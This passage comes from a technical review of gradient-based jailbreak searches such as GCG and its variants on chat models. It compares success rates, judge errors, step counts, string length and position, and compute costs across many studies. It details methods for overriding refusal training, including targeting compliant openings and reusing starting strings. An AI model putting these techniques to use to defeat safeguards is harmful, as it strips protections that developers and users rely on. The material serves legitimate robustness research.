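Changing the cut-off did not make the judges reliable. One measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one. For JailJudge, on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, this was 0.64 for GCG and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, for the version of GCG by Geisler and colleagues that uses a judge's scores to guide the search. Such a search can find strings that exploit the judge's mistakes instead of making the model comply.

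These figures don't mean that half of all verdicts are wrong, because the selection left out nearly all plain refusals, which make up most answers to an attack and which any judge can recognise. It kept answers that one judge had already got wrong, and others may well get them wrong too. The study also didn't test GPT-4o, so the accuracy of Tan and colleagues' stricter figures is unknown.

A judge's false positives matter most when an attack gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless answers is about 63%. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the wording. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest after. The same problem arises in a GCG run if the attacker checks an answer at every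 step and stops at the first apparent success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. If the reported rate is 60% and half of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 30%. This removes false successes but can't restore any real ones that the judge missed. Another remedy is to count a request as a success only after collecting several flagged answers for it. Using several judges helps less, because on some requests they all gave the same wrong verdict.

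The study also found that human labellers rated answers from late in an attack no more harmful than answers from early on. They saw only flagged answers, so this doesn't rule out that the search helps. A search could produce many more flagged answers as it goes on while the harmful share among them stays the same.

### What the string adds

Even with a perfect judge, an attack's success rate needs to be compared with how often the model complies without an adversarial string. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) put harmful questions from StrongREJECT to several Qwen2.5 models and used GPT-4o as the judge. The 14-billion-parameter model refused 98.1% of the questions, but the 0.5-billion-parameter model refused only 55.6%, so it answered about 44% without any attack.

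Tan and colleagues reported 62.6% on the same small model. They used different requests, so subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong, but a substantial part of the 62.6% may come from requests the model would have complied with without a string. They report the compliance rate without a string only for the largest model they attacked, where it was about zero.

Researchers can reasonably account for requests that a model answers without an adversarial string in more than one way. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 requests without a string and 70 with one, including the original 40. The success rate is 70%, and the gain is 30 percentage points. Howe and colleagues leave out the requests that the model answered without the string, so the string succeeded on 30 of the remaining 60, or 50%. A reader who sees only one of these three numbers can't work out the others.

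A string of random tokens would be an even better comparison. If a model barely refuses a request, any disturbance might make it answer, and that success should not be attributed to the search. Such successes are probably rare, since the random strings that Ciosek and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 worked on fewer than one request in ten.

### The 2023 experiments on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues built the AdvBench benchmark for their original experiments, and much later work uses it. It has 500 harmful requests, on themes such as threats, misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. It also has 500 harmful texts, 3 to 44 tokens long, that the attacker must make the model reproduce exactly.

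The exact texts avoid the problem of judging success, because a computer can check whether the output matches. They also need no baseline, since a model would almost never produce a particular 16-token sentence by chance. In this test, the attacker's tokens made up the whole user message, with no request attached, so it measures how far the attacker can control the output more than whether a string can override a refusal.

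In this test, GCG beat AutoPrompt on Vicuna 7B by 88% to 25%. On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the paper's table gives GCG 57% and AutoPrompt 3%, although the text gives 55% for GCG in one place. The two continuous methods, GBDA and PEZ, failed every time, even though each ran 16 attempts at once and kept the best.

For the harmful requests, Zou and colleagues tried two arrangements. In one, they searched for a separate string for each of 100 requests. In the other, they searched for a single string on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. Every search ran for 500 steps. The table shows the success rates:

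| Search | Vicuna, separate strings | Vicuna, shared string | Llama 2, separate strings | Llama 2, shared string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 11% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 95% | 98% | 45% | 35% |
| GCG | 99% | 98% | 56% | 84% |

On Vicuna, the two best methods, GCG and AutoPrompt, did about equally well when any compliant answer counted as success, though AutoPrompt was far behind at producing exact texts. Vicuna had been trained to refuse using example answers alone, and a search didn't have to be very good to undo that. Llama 2 was also trained on human preferences, and its refusals were harder to override. Even there, GCG led AutoPrompt by only 11 points when each request had its own string, a difference that could be chance with 100 requests. GCG's lead was 49 points when requests shared a string.

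These results are poor evidence about current models, because both models date from 2023 and the success rate depends heavily on the details of a run. In Cakar and colleagues' experiment, the string that two classifiers scored at 0% also came from running GCG on Llama 2 7B, but for 200 steps instead of 500.

### Why a shared string could beat separate searches

On Llama 2, GCG did better with one string shared across all requests than with a separate string for each. The shared string worked on 22 of the 25 requests used in the search and 84 of 100 new ones, while the separate strings worked on 56 out of 100. This can happen because a search of 500 steps doesn't find the best possible string. If it did, the separate strings would do at least as well, since a shared string has the harder task of working on many requests.

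One likely reason is that when the shared search adds a second request, its string already weakens refusals somewhat, which is a better starting point than a row of exclamation marks. A separate search starts from the exclamation marks for every request, and if it gets stuck, it fails on that request.

Another possible reason is that summing the losses filters out swaps that lower the loss without weakening the refusal. For example, a swap that makes the word "poem" more likely can do this on the tea request, but it doesn't lower the loss on the request for a scone recipe. All the targets begin with the same kind of agreement, so a swap that makes agreement more likely lowers every loss in the sum.

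The two percentages also measure different things, because the 56% summarises 100 searches and the 84% describes one string from a single search. Strings from different runs can vary a great deal in how many requests they work on. Sharing a string does not always help, since AutoPrompt's success on Llama 2 fell from 45% with separate strings to 35% with a shared one. Repeating the shared search from many starting points would show how much of GCG's gain was luck.

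Over 500 steps, the shared search took at most 6.4 million runs of the model, against 25.6 million for the 100 separate searches. If one string could override refusals on 84% of similar requests, then working strings probably existed for most of the 44 requests on which the separate searches failed, so the 56% success rate understated how vulnerable Llama 2 was.

### Three newer models

Tan and colleagues repeated the direct attack on Qwen2.5-0.5B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and GPT-OSS-20B, all released in 2024 or 2025. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They describe their attack on it as the first demonstration of a direct GCG attack on a model of that size. Each search ran for 200 steps with 100 candidates per step and shortlists of 256 tokens, and they repeated every attack ten times from different random starts.

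They used AdvBench and a second set of 100 requests for harmful computer code, which GPT-4o wrote for them. These are the average success rates, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Model | AdvBench, phrase list | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding, phrase list | Coding, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% (2.1) | 62.6% (3.5) | 92.7% (2.4) | 66.1% (4.4) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 68.7% (5.1) | 39.9% (3.2) | 80.6% (3.5) | 63.4% (3.9) |
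| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0% (2.0) | – | 12.3% (4.2) |

There is no phrase-list success rate for GPT-OSS-20B because its reasoning rarely contains stock refusal phrases, so the list would have counted nearly everything as a success.

Tan and colleagues conclude that coding requests are more vulnerable on all three models. The difference is clear on LLaMA-3.2-1B and fairly clear on GPT-OSS-20B. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it is small when GPT-4o judges the responses and slightly reversed when they are judged by the phrase list. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons about whether its answer would be harmful is worse at recognising harm in code than in ordinary prose. That might explain the result on GPT-OSS-20B, but the largest difference was on LLaMA-3.2-1B, which does not reason this way before answering. A simpler explanation may be that LLaMA-3.2-1B refuses fewer coding requests even without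 the adversarial string. Testing the requests without the string would have settled this.

GPT-4o also rated the successful answers for severity, breadth of possible harm, and novelty. The few successes on GPT-OSS-20B scored high on the first two but low on novelty, meaning they mostly repeated familiar material.

### Do larger models resist the search?

The other main conclusion is that success falls as models get larger. Tan and colleagues propose that a larger model has a more complicated loss, with more dead ends where a search can get stuck. Their results fit this idea, but other differences between the models could explain the results equally well. The experiment included only one model at each size, and the three models come from different developers, who trained them to refuse in different ways. Only the largest model reasons before it answers.

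The search was also small, testing 20,000 candidates per run, compared with 256,000 in the original experiments. If larger models just take longer to attack, a short search would make them look resistant. A better search can succeed much more often on the same models. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7% by continuing from several strings instead of only one.

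A fairer test compares several sizes from one family. Howe and colleagues ran GCG on the Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, with strings of 10 tokens and 128 candidates per step. Success fell steadily as size increased. They counted only requests that each model had refused before the attack, so the higher success rates on small models can't be explained by those models answering more from the start. If anything, this rule makes the small models look more resistant, because the 0.5-billion-parameter model had already answered nearly half the questions, and the ones left were probably those it was most inclined to refuse.

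Cakar and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 3 family. They used 500 steps of a continuous search related to GBDA, rather than GCG itself, and judged the answers with a phrase list:

| Gemma 3 model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 100% |
| 1 billion | 57.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.6% |
| 12 billion | 0% |

The highest success rate is weak evidence, because the smallest model's answers had become incoherent and so contained no refusals. The lowest, zero, is more convincing, because a phrase list mostly errs by counting too many successes. Still, Cakar and colleagues had limited computing power and say only that larger models resisted at the settings they could run.

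Size alone does not seem to explain the steady trend in the chat models. Howe and colleagues also attacked models they had trained for simple classification tasks, such as spotting spam, with no refusal training. These included Pythia, a family of open models with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100% on the smallest Pythia model to under 20% on the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Howe and colleagues attribute the trend in the chat models to larger models learning more from each example of safety training.

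Comparisons between models of similar size support the same conclusion. In the runs by Ciosek and colleagues, GCG succeeded about ten times as often on Qwen2.5-3B as on the newer Qwen3-4B, a difference that one billion extra parameters can hardly explain. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) reports success rates of 54% on Llama 2 7B and 28% on Llama 3 8B, from running GCG for 150 steps on 50 AdvBench requests with the HarmBench classifier as the judge. This comparison is weaker evidence because the paper doesn't make clear whether these were the chat versions, and a model without refusal training has little for a string to override.

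The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Tan and colleagues make. Within a family of chat models, searches of a fixed length have succeeded less often on larger models, probably because refusal training works better on them, but a longer search may still succeed. Howe and colleagues found that, on the classification tasks, success rose smoothly with the computing power used for the attack, at every model size. Attacks needed more steps to succeed on larger Pythia models, but about the same number on Qwen2.5 models of any size. Each step takes more computation on a larger model, roughly in proportion to its parameters, so a step on a 14-billion-parameter model takes about 28 times as much as a step on one with 0.5 billion.

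### Models that reason before answering

Choosing a target is harder for a reasoning model because it writes a stretch of working, often hundreds of tokens long, before its answer. If the search places "Sure, here is a poem about tea" straight after the template's closing tokens, the target falls at the start of the reasoning. Targeting the answer would require the reasoning that precedes it, which can change with every candidate string.

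Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, aimed GCG at the start of the reasoning because they considered the answer infeasible to target. They attacked two versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters that they had trained to reason about safety. The first learned by copying reasoning from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the second by reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. Their figures imply that GCG succeeded on about 18% of HarmBench requests with the first version and 10% with the second. A model of this size can therefore resist much direct search, which is further evidence that training matters as well as size.

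The attack often disrupted the reasoning without producing a harmful answer. In 31% of cases, the version trained by reinforcement learning never wrote the marker that ends its reasoning. Sometimes it began to comply and then switched to a refusal. In other cases, it wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, ended the reasoning section and then gave a second, safe answer.

That last pattern shows another problem with how success is judged. When the marker was present, Kim and colleagues judged only the text after it, so a harmful answer followed by a safe one counted as a successful defence. Someone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning and would still have the harmful text, so the 10% may be too low for such an attacker. Kim and colleagues also expect that more computing power or a better target, such as the opening of reasoning that leads to compliance, would strengthen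 the attack.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares the standard and "thinking" versions of a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Strings optimised for single tasks succeeded 24.4% of the time on the standard version and 21.7% on the thinking one, while universal strings succeeded 29.6% and 22.3% of the time. Reasoning lowered the success rates a little, but these strings came from a search on the much smaller Qwen3-4B, and a search on the thinking model itself might find more effective ones.

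## How many steps and how many tokens a search needs

In the original GCG experiments, Zou and colleagues gave every search 500 steps to find a 20-token string, although Llama 2 takes far more searching than Vicuna. Later studies changed the number of steps, the length of the string, its place in the prompt and the starting string.

### The cost of a standard run

A full run tests 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 in total. Testing all of the roughly 640,000 single-token swaps at every step would take 320 million tests, 1,250 times as many.

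Those 256,000 tests cover about one in $10^{85}$ of the possible 20-token strings. The search can succeed only if working strings are numerous or the loss guides the search towards them. Working strings do seem to be numerous. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a model trained to generate adversarial strings, using examples found by GCG that included 200 different working strings for each request.

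Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) timed the search on A800 data-centre graphics processors in *Mask-GCG*. With a limit of 250 steps, a 20-token search took an average of 18 minutes on Llama 2 7B and 27 minutes on Llama 2 13B, but only 74 seconds on Vicuna 7B. The two 7-billion-parameter models should take about the same time per step, so the Vicuna searches probably stopped early because they had found a working string. Since the Llama 2 searches ran for at most 250 steps, these times imply that the Vicuna searches averaged at most about 17 steps.

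### Step limits, first successes and lowest losses

The step count a paper reports for a search may be the limit set in advance, the step at which a judge first accepted an answer, or the step at which the loss was lowest. A single run might have a limit of 500, a first success at step 40 and its lowest loss at step 430.

The table compares three studies that used GCG to find a separate string for each request. Zou and colleagues limited each search to 500 steps, and Mu and colleagues limited it to 250. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ended each search as soon as GPT-4 judged an answer harmful, and reported the average number of steps per search.

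| Model | Success, limit of 500 | Success, limit of 250 | Success, stopped by GPT-4 | Mean steps to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 99% | 98% | 80% | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | 86% | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 | – | – | 68% | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 56% | 79 |
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 58% | 52% | 138 |
| Llama 2 13B | – | 74% | 58% | 142 |

Searches that succeeded usually did so well before step 500. Halving the step limit also made no visible difference on the two models that allow a comparison, although the studies judged success differently. Mu and colleagues judged it with a phrase list, which may have inflated their figures.

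The last column probably understates the work involved, for two reasons. It appears to average only the searches that succeeded. If the 48% that failed on Llama 2 7B had each run for 500 steps, the average over all searches would be about 310 steps instead of 138. GPT-4 also accepted some barely harmful answers, which ended those searches too soon. Jeong and colleagues noticed this because some attacks did better when the model had a defence. The defence blocked the weak answers before they reached GPT-4, so the search continued and found stronger strings.

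The lowest loss tends to come much later. When Zou and colleagues optimised one string on four models at once, the loss fell steeply in the first half of the run and then flattened. Continuing to the lowest loss may not be worthwhile, because *AmpleGCG-Plus* reports that many candidates with a higher loss also work. GCG discards these after each step. The variant AugmentedGCG keeps them all and tries them on the model, which raises the success rate but requires the model to generate many more answers. Long runs can also make a string less likely to work on other models.

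### Whether more steps keep helping

Howe and colleagues give a formula for how success grows with the computation spent on an attack. Let $\rho$ be the success rate and $\kappa$ the amount of computation. If the logarithm of the odds of success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, then

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b \kappa^a$$

where $a$ is the slope of the line and $b$ sets its height. Multiplying the computation by ten multiplies the odds by $10^a$. While successes are rare, the success rate grows roughly as $\kappa^a$. Once failures are rare, the failure rate shrinks roughly as $\kappa^{-a}$.

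Suppose $a$ is 1 and an attack succeeds 10% of the time at one unit of computation:

| Units of computation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% | 88% |

The second unit adds 8 percentage points, while the last 32 units together add only 10. Going from 90% to 99% would take 11 times the computation, or 121 times if $a$ were 0.5. Under the formula, returns diminish but the success rate keeps rising towards 100%. Howe and colleagues found that the slope was often lower for larger models.

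The evidence for the formula comes mainly from attacks on classifiers, with strings of 10 tokens. Some of those attacks needed only 2 to 10 steps, so the formula may not describe long searches against refusals. It also can't show whether a search has got stuck.

*Breadth Beats Depth* suggests that long searches often get stuck. Its method, BOSS, divides the usual 500 steps into ten separate searches of 30 steps and four continuations of 50 steps. Although no string goes through more than 80 steps, this split raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 43.7% to 78.7%. Each method searched for a single string using 20 HarmBench requests, and the test used 200 requests.

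BOSS also changes how the search chooses between finished strings. GCG would pick the one with the lowest average loss over the 20 requests, but a few easy requests can lower the average while the hard ones still fail. BOSS first counts the requests with a loss below a threshold, then gives extra weight to the requests with the highest losses. When BOSS still chose the final string by average loss, success was only 55.0%. Much of the improvement therefore came from picking a better string at the end, which is more evidence that the lowest loss doesn't identify the best string.

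### The minimum length

A longer string gives the attacker more combinations to choose from. Suppose an attacker wants to be able to make a model write *any* sequence of $T$ tokens. There are $V^T$ such sequences and $V^L$ strings of length $L$. If the model always picks its most likely next token, each string leads to only one output, so the attacker needs at least as many strings as sequences:

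$$V^L \geq V^T, \quad \text{which means} \quad L \geq T$$

This is the minimum length needed to be able to force any possible sequence. A particular sequence may need a much shorter string, especially if the model is already likely to produce it.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested how many input tokens an attacker must replace in practice to force a chosen output. He gave Pythia-70M, a small model with no refusal training, 40 random tokens and tried to make it continue with a random target. He went through the positions in order, tried every token in the vocabulary at each one and kept the best. For an even chance of success, he had to replace 11.7 tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two tokens and 33.4 for four. Fort puts the overall rate at about eight input tokens per output token. A search that returned to earlier positions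 might need fewer.

Attacking the embeddings directly was far more powerful. Fort could dictate about 24 tokens of output from the same model by changing the embedding at one position. The length of text he could force grew in proportion to the number of positions he controlled, in models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. An embedding in Pythia-70M is 512 16-bit numbers, which hold about 500 times as much information as a choice of one token. The embedding attack was about 200 times as powerful as the token attack when measured. Fort takes this rough agreement as evidence that an attack's power depends on how much information the attacker controls.

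It is easier to force a model to output ordinary sentences than random tokens. In the exact-text test on Vicuna, GCG succeeded 88% of the time with 20-token strings and targets that averaged 16 tokens, or only about 1.25 string tokens per target token. Some of the difference may be because GCG is a better search than Fort's.

Overriding a refusal should take even less, because the attacker only needs to change the opening of the reply. In the earlier invented example, the model began with "Sure" in one of every 100,000 replies. Making that opening nearly certain takes about 17 bits, and one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries 15. At Fort's rate of eight to one, about nine tokens would be enough. This estimate is rough because his model had no refusals to override, but the 10-token strings used by Howe and colleagues did override refusals in Qwen2.5 models.

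### Experiments with longer strings

About ten tokens can be enough, but a longer string can make the search easier by offering more ways to lower the loss. Mu and colleagues compared strings of 20 and 30 tokens on 50 requests. With the longer strings, success rose from 58% to 64% on Llama 2 7B, from 74% to 80% on Llama 2 13B and from 98% to 100% on Vicuna. These gains amount to at most three requests per model, and the searches took between 17% and 59% longer.

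*Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* tested a wider range of lengths, with 500 steps for each. It compared ordinary GCG with a search that alternates between targeting the first token and targeting the whole opening. Each search looked for one string to use on many requests, and these are the success rates on 159 new ones:

| Tokens | Llama 2, GCG | Llama 2, alternating | OpenChat, GCG | OpenChat, alternating |
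|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.5% | 37.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| 40 | 17.0% | 46.5% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| 60 | 34.0% | 35.8% | 67.9% | 74.8% |
| 80 | 34.6% | 42.1% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 52.2% | 56.0% | 90.6% |

With ordinary GCG, longer strings helped on Llama 2 but hurt on OpenChat, another open chat model, probably because 500 steps can change each token an average of 25 times in a 20-token string but only five times in a 100-token string. The alternating search did best at 100 tokens on both models, so longer strings can work on OpenChat, but GCG failed to find good ones. The uneven results between 20 and 100 tokens may be chance, since strings from different runs vary a lot.

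*LARGO* (2025), a gradient-based method that produces more natural text, also succeeded more often with longer strings. Its success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 13.0% with 50 tokens to 19.5% with 100, 42.0% with 200 and 65.0% with 300. These figures can't be compared directly with GCG's. Natural text probably needs more tokens for the same effect because grammar and meaning limit which token can come next.

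Some models trained to resist adversarial strings require longer strings and longer searches. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studied models trained never to write the word "purple". Three of them had also been trained on attacks, and the search that broke them used strings of 100 to 300 tokens and ran for 500 to 3,000 steps. The search succeeded easily with these settings, so a shorter search might also have worked. Across all the models in the study, finding a string took an average of 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

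Extra length probably has diminishing returns too. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied models trained on strings of one length and attacked with strings of another. They proved a limit on the error an attack can cause in a simplified model. The limit depends on the ratio of the square root of the attack's length to the training length. Quadrupling the attack's length only doubles this ratio. In experiments on five chat models, with strings of up to 120 tokens, success rose with the same ratio. The experiments are better evidence about chatbots because the proof covers a single-layer model doing linear regression.

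### Which tokens a string can lose

A 20-token string might contain a few tokens that matter and many that the search never improved. Mu and colleagues tested this by giving each position a mask, a number between zero and one that multiplies the token's embedding. A mask near zero almost removes the token. The search adjusts the masks along with the tokens, with a small penalty for high mask values. It then deletes tokens whose masks fall below a threshold, and restores them if the loss rises.

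Few tokens could be removed. With 20-token strings, the method removed an average of 5.8% of the tokens on Llama 2 7B, 5.2% on Llama 2 13B and 1.4% on Vicuna, or about one token per string on the Llama models and less on Vicuna. With 30-token strings, the average over the three models was 7.5%, or about two tokens. The largest cut shortened a 30-token string to 18. The deleted tokens tended to be punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", while tokens with more meaning usually stayed.

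The deletions did not clearly reduce the average success rate, which stayed at 77% for 20-token strings and fell from 81% to 78% for 30-token strings, a drop within the margin of error. The percentages suggest that nearly every token in a typical string contributes something, although Mu and colleagues describe their results as revealing "significant token redundancy". Some of the extra tokens deleted from 30-token strings may have been leftover padding, because the longer searches began with more exclamation marks.

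The method also reduced the average search time by about 17%, far more than the deletions alone would explain. Most of the reduction came from Llama 2 7B, where 20-token searches took 29% less time and their success rate rose from 58% to 68%. Searches that succeed can stop early, which may account for much of the difference.

These results don't give the shortest length that would work, because a token can be essential to one string even if a search that started with fewer tokens would have found a different string that works without it.

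### Where in the prompt the tokens go

GCG normally puts its tokens after the request. Jeong and colleagues tested whether this is the best place by inserting five tokens at every possible point in 50 requests, one point at a time, and running GCG on Llama 2 7B for 100 steps. Putting the tokens at the end never gave the lowest loss.

The end was only one of many possible places, so it would rarely have been the best by chance either. If each request had 15 possible places, chance alone would have made the end the best in about three of the 50. The result shows that the end has no special advantage under these conditions, but it is little help in judging how much worse the end is. It also concerns the loss after a short search with very few tokens, not successful attacks.

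Jeong and colleagues then spread 20 tokens across several places in each request. To choose the places, they inserted test tokens everywhere and measured attention, the weights that control how much one token affects the model's processing of another. They put more of the string where the test tokens most influenced the template's closing tokens. On Llama 2 7B, success rose from 52% to 80%, and the average number of steps to success fell from 138 to 41. The success rate did not change on Mistral or Qwen2.5. The number of steps fell slightly on Mistral and rose slightly on Qwen2.5 and Vicuna, so the method helped mainly on the models that were hardest to attack.

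A different study moved the whole string to the front. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, optimised strings at either the start or the end of 100 requests. They then also tried each string in the other position and counted a success if either worked, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Optimised at the start | Then tried in both places | Optimised at the end | Then tried in both places |
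|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Placing the string at the end worked better on four of the five models, although the gap was large only on Mistral and Qwen2.5. The start therefore isn't generally a better position, and the gains Jeong and colleagues found probably depend on choosing positions to suit each request. Eddoubi and colleagues correctly conclude that tests with a fixed position overestimate how well models resist attack, but trying both positions also gives the attacker a second attempt and the judge a second chance to make a mistake.

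The string's position also affects how much computation each step takes. If the string comes last, the model can process the request once and reuse the stored results for every candidate, but if it comes first, the model has to process the whole request again after each change. Attacks at the beginning took so much more computation that Howe and colleagues ran them only once, instead of repeating them from several random starts. Spreading the string through the request also prevents some of this reuse, so cutting the number of steps by two-thirds may not cut the computation by as much.

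### Starting from an earlier string

A search that starts from exclamation marks spends many steps making the first target token likely. In the runs plotted in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, GCG's loss on that token was still above 10 after 100 steps on Llama 2, while a search that targeted only the first token brought the loss almost to zero in the same number of steps. Few of the resulting strings produced harmful answers. When the search continued from them with the whole opening as its target, success peaked after about 100 more steps, at a level that ordinary GCG had not reached by step 500.

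The search can also start from a string found on another model. The next table shows success on Llama 2 with starting strings from each of three other open models. All the searches had 500 steps in total, including those spent finding the starting string. Ordinary GCG, run entirely on Llama 2, succeeded on 19.5% of requests.

| Model that supplied the start | Start found by ordinary GCG | Start found by targeting the first token |
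|---|---|---|
| Starling | 12.6% | 29.6% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 28.9% |
| OpenChat | 23.3% | 25.2% |

Starting from an ordinary GCG string helped slightly in two cases but did worse than starting from exclamation marks in the third, so reusing an earlier string doesn't always help. The first-token strings probably adapt better because they haven't been fitted to the wording of particular targets.

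A search for a long string can also start from a shorter one. The same study took a 20-token string for Llama 2, repeated it to fill a longer space and searched for another 500 steps. Success on new requests was 32.1% at 40 tokens, 45.3% at 60, 54.7% at 80 and 51.6% at 100. All four rates were higher than ordinary GCG's at the same length, but some of the gain may come from the extra steps, because these searches had 1,000 steps in total instead of 500.

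An attacker with many requests can reuse one starting string for all of them. If finding that string takes 500 steps and adapting it to each request takes 50 more, 100 requests would take 5,500 steps, compared with 50,000 for separate searches of 500 steps each.

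## Search methods compared at equal computing cost

Step counts are a poor measure of computation because some methods do much more per step than others. A GCG step runs the model on hundreds of candidate strings, while a step of a continuous search may run it only a few times. A method that needs half as many steps can therefore use more computation than the one it replaces.

### From operations to steps

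A better unit is the floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition. A model uses each of its $N$ parameters in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass over $n$ tokens takes about $2Nn$ operations. A backward pass takes about twice as many:

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2Nn, \qquad C_{\text{backward}} \approx 4Nn$$

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) use this estimate in *Claudini* to give competing searches the same budget, which is $10^{17}$ operations in most tests. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a sequence of 25 tokens, one forward pass takes $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ operations, so the budget allows about 285,000 passes.

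A standard GCG step tests 512 candidates and computes one gradient, which takes as much compute as three forward passes. At 515 passes per step, the budget allows about 555 steps. A continuous search that adjusts a single mixture and then tests the rounded string uses about four passes per step, so the same budget allows more than 71,000 steps. Longer prompts require more compute per pass. If a template and a request bring the sequence to 100 tokens, the budget allows about 139 GCG steps.

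Measured in passes through the model, the original comparison of GCG with GBDA and PEZ gave GCG much more computation. Zou and colleagues ran every method for 500 steps, which comes to 257,500 passes for GCG. Even with 16 attempts at once, GBDA and PEZ would each have used about 24,000 passes to compute their gradients.

Running time is easier to measure than the number of operations, but it depends on hardware and software. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for counting operations, both for this reason and because a count puts gradient steps, calls to a second model and calls to a judge on one scale. Anyone who knows the hardware can convert operation counts into energy or money.

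The estimate can also be too high, because it leaves out the savings from reusing stored results for the part of the prompt that all candidates share. *Accelerating Suffix Jailbreak attacks with Prefix-Shared KV-cache* (2026) applies this reuse to six attacks, including GCG, to save time and memory while preserving their success rates.

Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, give both steps and times for several searches on Llama 2 7B, all run on the same hardware with the same code:

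| Method | Success | Mean steps | Seconds per step | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 | 8.9 | 4,549 |
| Momentum (MAC) | 56% | 503 | 8.9 | 4,512 |
| Several swaps at once (MAGIC) | 74% | 334 | 8.9 | 2,989 |
| Probe sampling | 60% | 429 | 3.4 | 1,463 |

Probe sampling takes 95 more steps than MAGIC but finishes in half the time. It uses a small draft model to filter the candidate strings, so the large model tests fewer of them. However, MAGIC succeeds more often.

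A step count can also leave out work done beforehand. I-GCG, a variant from 2024, averaged 55 steps in the same study, but it started from a string already found for another request. Such a start reduced plain GCG from 510 steps to 64. Xu and colleagues, who start the same way, use 1,000 steps to find the starting string.

### Changing the objective and the ranking

The TAO-Attack method of Xu and colleagues adds penalties to the loss to discourage answers that open with the target words but then turn harmless. The loss first penalises refusals that might follow the target opening. Once the opening appears, the loss penalises the continuation the model has just written, which pushes the search towards strings that produce a different one.

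The method also uses the ranking that puts a swap's direction before its size. Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama 2 7B:

| Version | Success | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG's ranking | 55% | 702 |
| Direction before size | 65% | 620 |
| Direction before size, refusal penalty | 100% | 261 |
| Direction before size, both penalties | 100% | 243 |

Another control used GCG with the new method's way of sampling from the shortlist, but without its ranking. Success stayed at 55%, so the sampling doesn't explain the gain. The ranking contributed little. All the rates are multiples of five, which would fit a test on 20 requests. If so, the gain from 55% to 65% means that two more requests succeeded.

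The larger improvement came with the refusal penalty, but that version also used a different target. The first two versions aimed for an opening in which the model admits that its answer is harmful, which Xu and colleagues argue conflicts with safety training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping the admission.

Starting from the same fixed string, TAO-Attack succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 2 in an average of 305 steps, while I-GCG succeeded on 68% in an average of 604. However, TAO-Attack's steps take longer because the model generates an answer during each one. Xu and colleagues measured 5.7 seconds per step for I-GCG and either 6.1 or 7.1 seconds for TAO-Attack, depending on which penalty was active. At those speeds, TAO-Attack's average run takes 37% to 46% less time than I-GCG's.

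### Momentum and several swaps at once

MAC adds momentum to GCG by averaging each gradient with earlier ones, so that the shortlist doesn't depend on one unusual gradient. In the runs by Li and colleagues, it raised the success rate by two percentage points and reduced the search by seven steps, which isn't a clear improvement. Momentum mattered far more in the continuous search by Hu and colleagues, which almost stopped working on Llama 2 without it.

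Li and colleagues' method, MAGIC, uses the current token's gradient, which GCG does not use when ranking replacements. If that gradient is positive, the current token is probably raising the loss, so replacing it should help.
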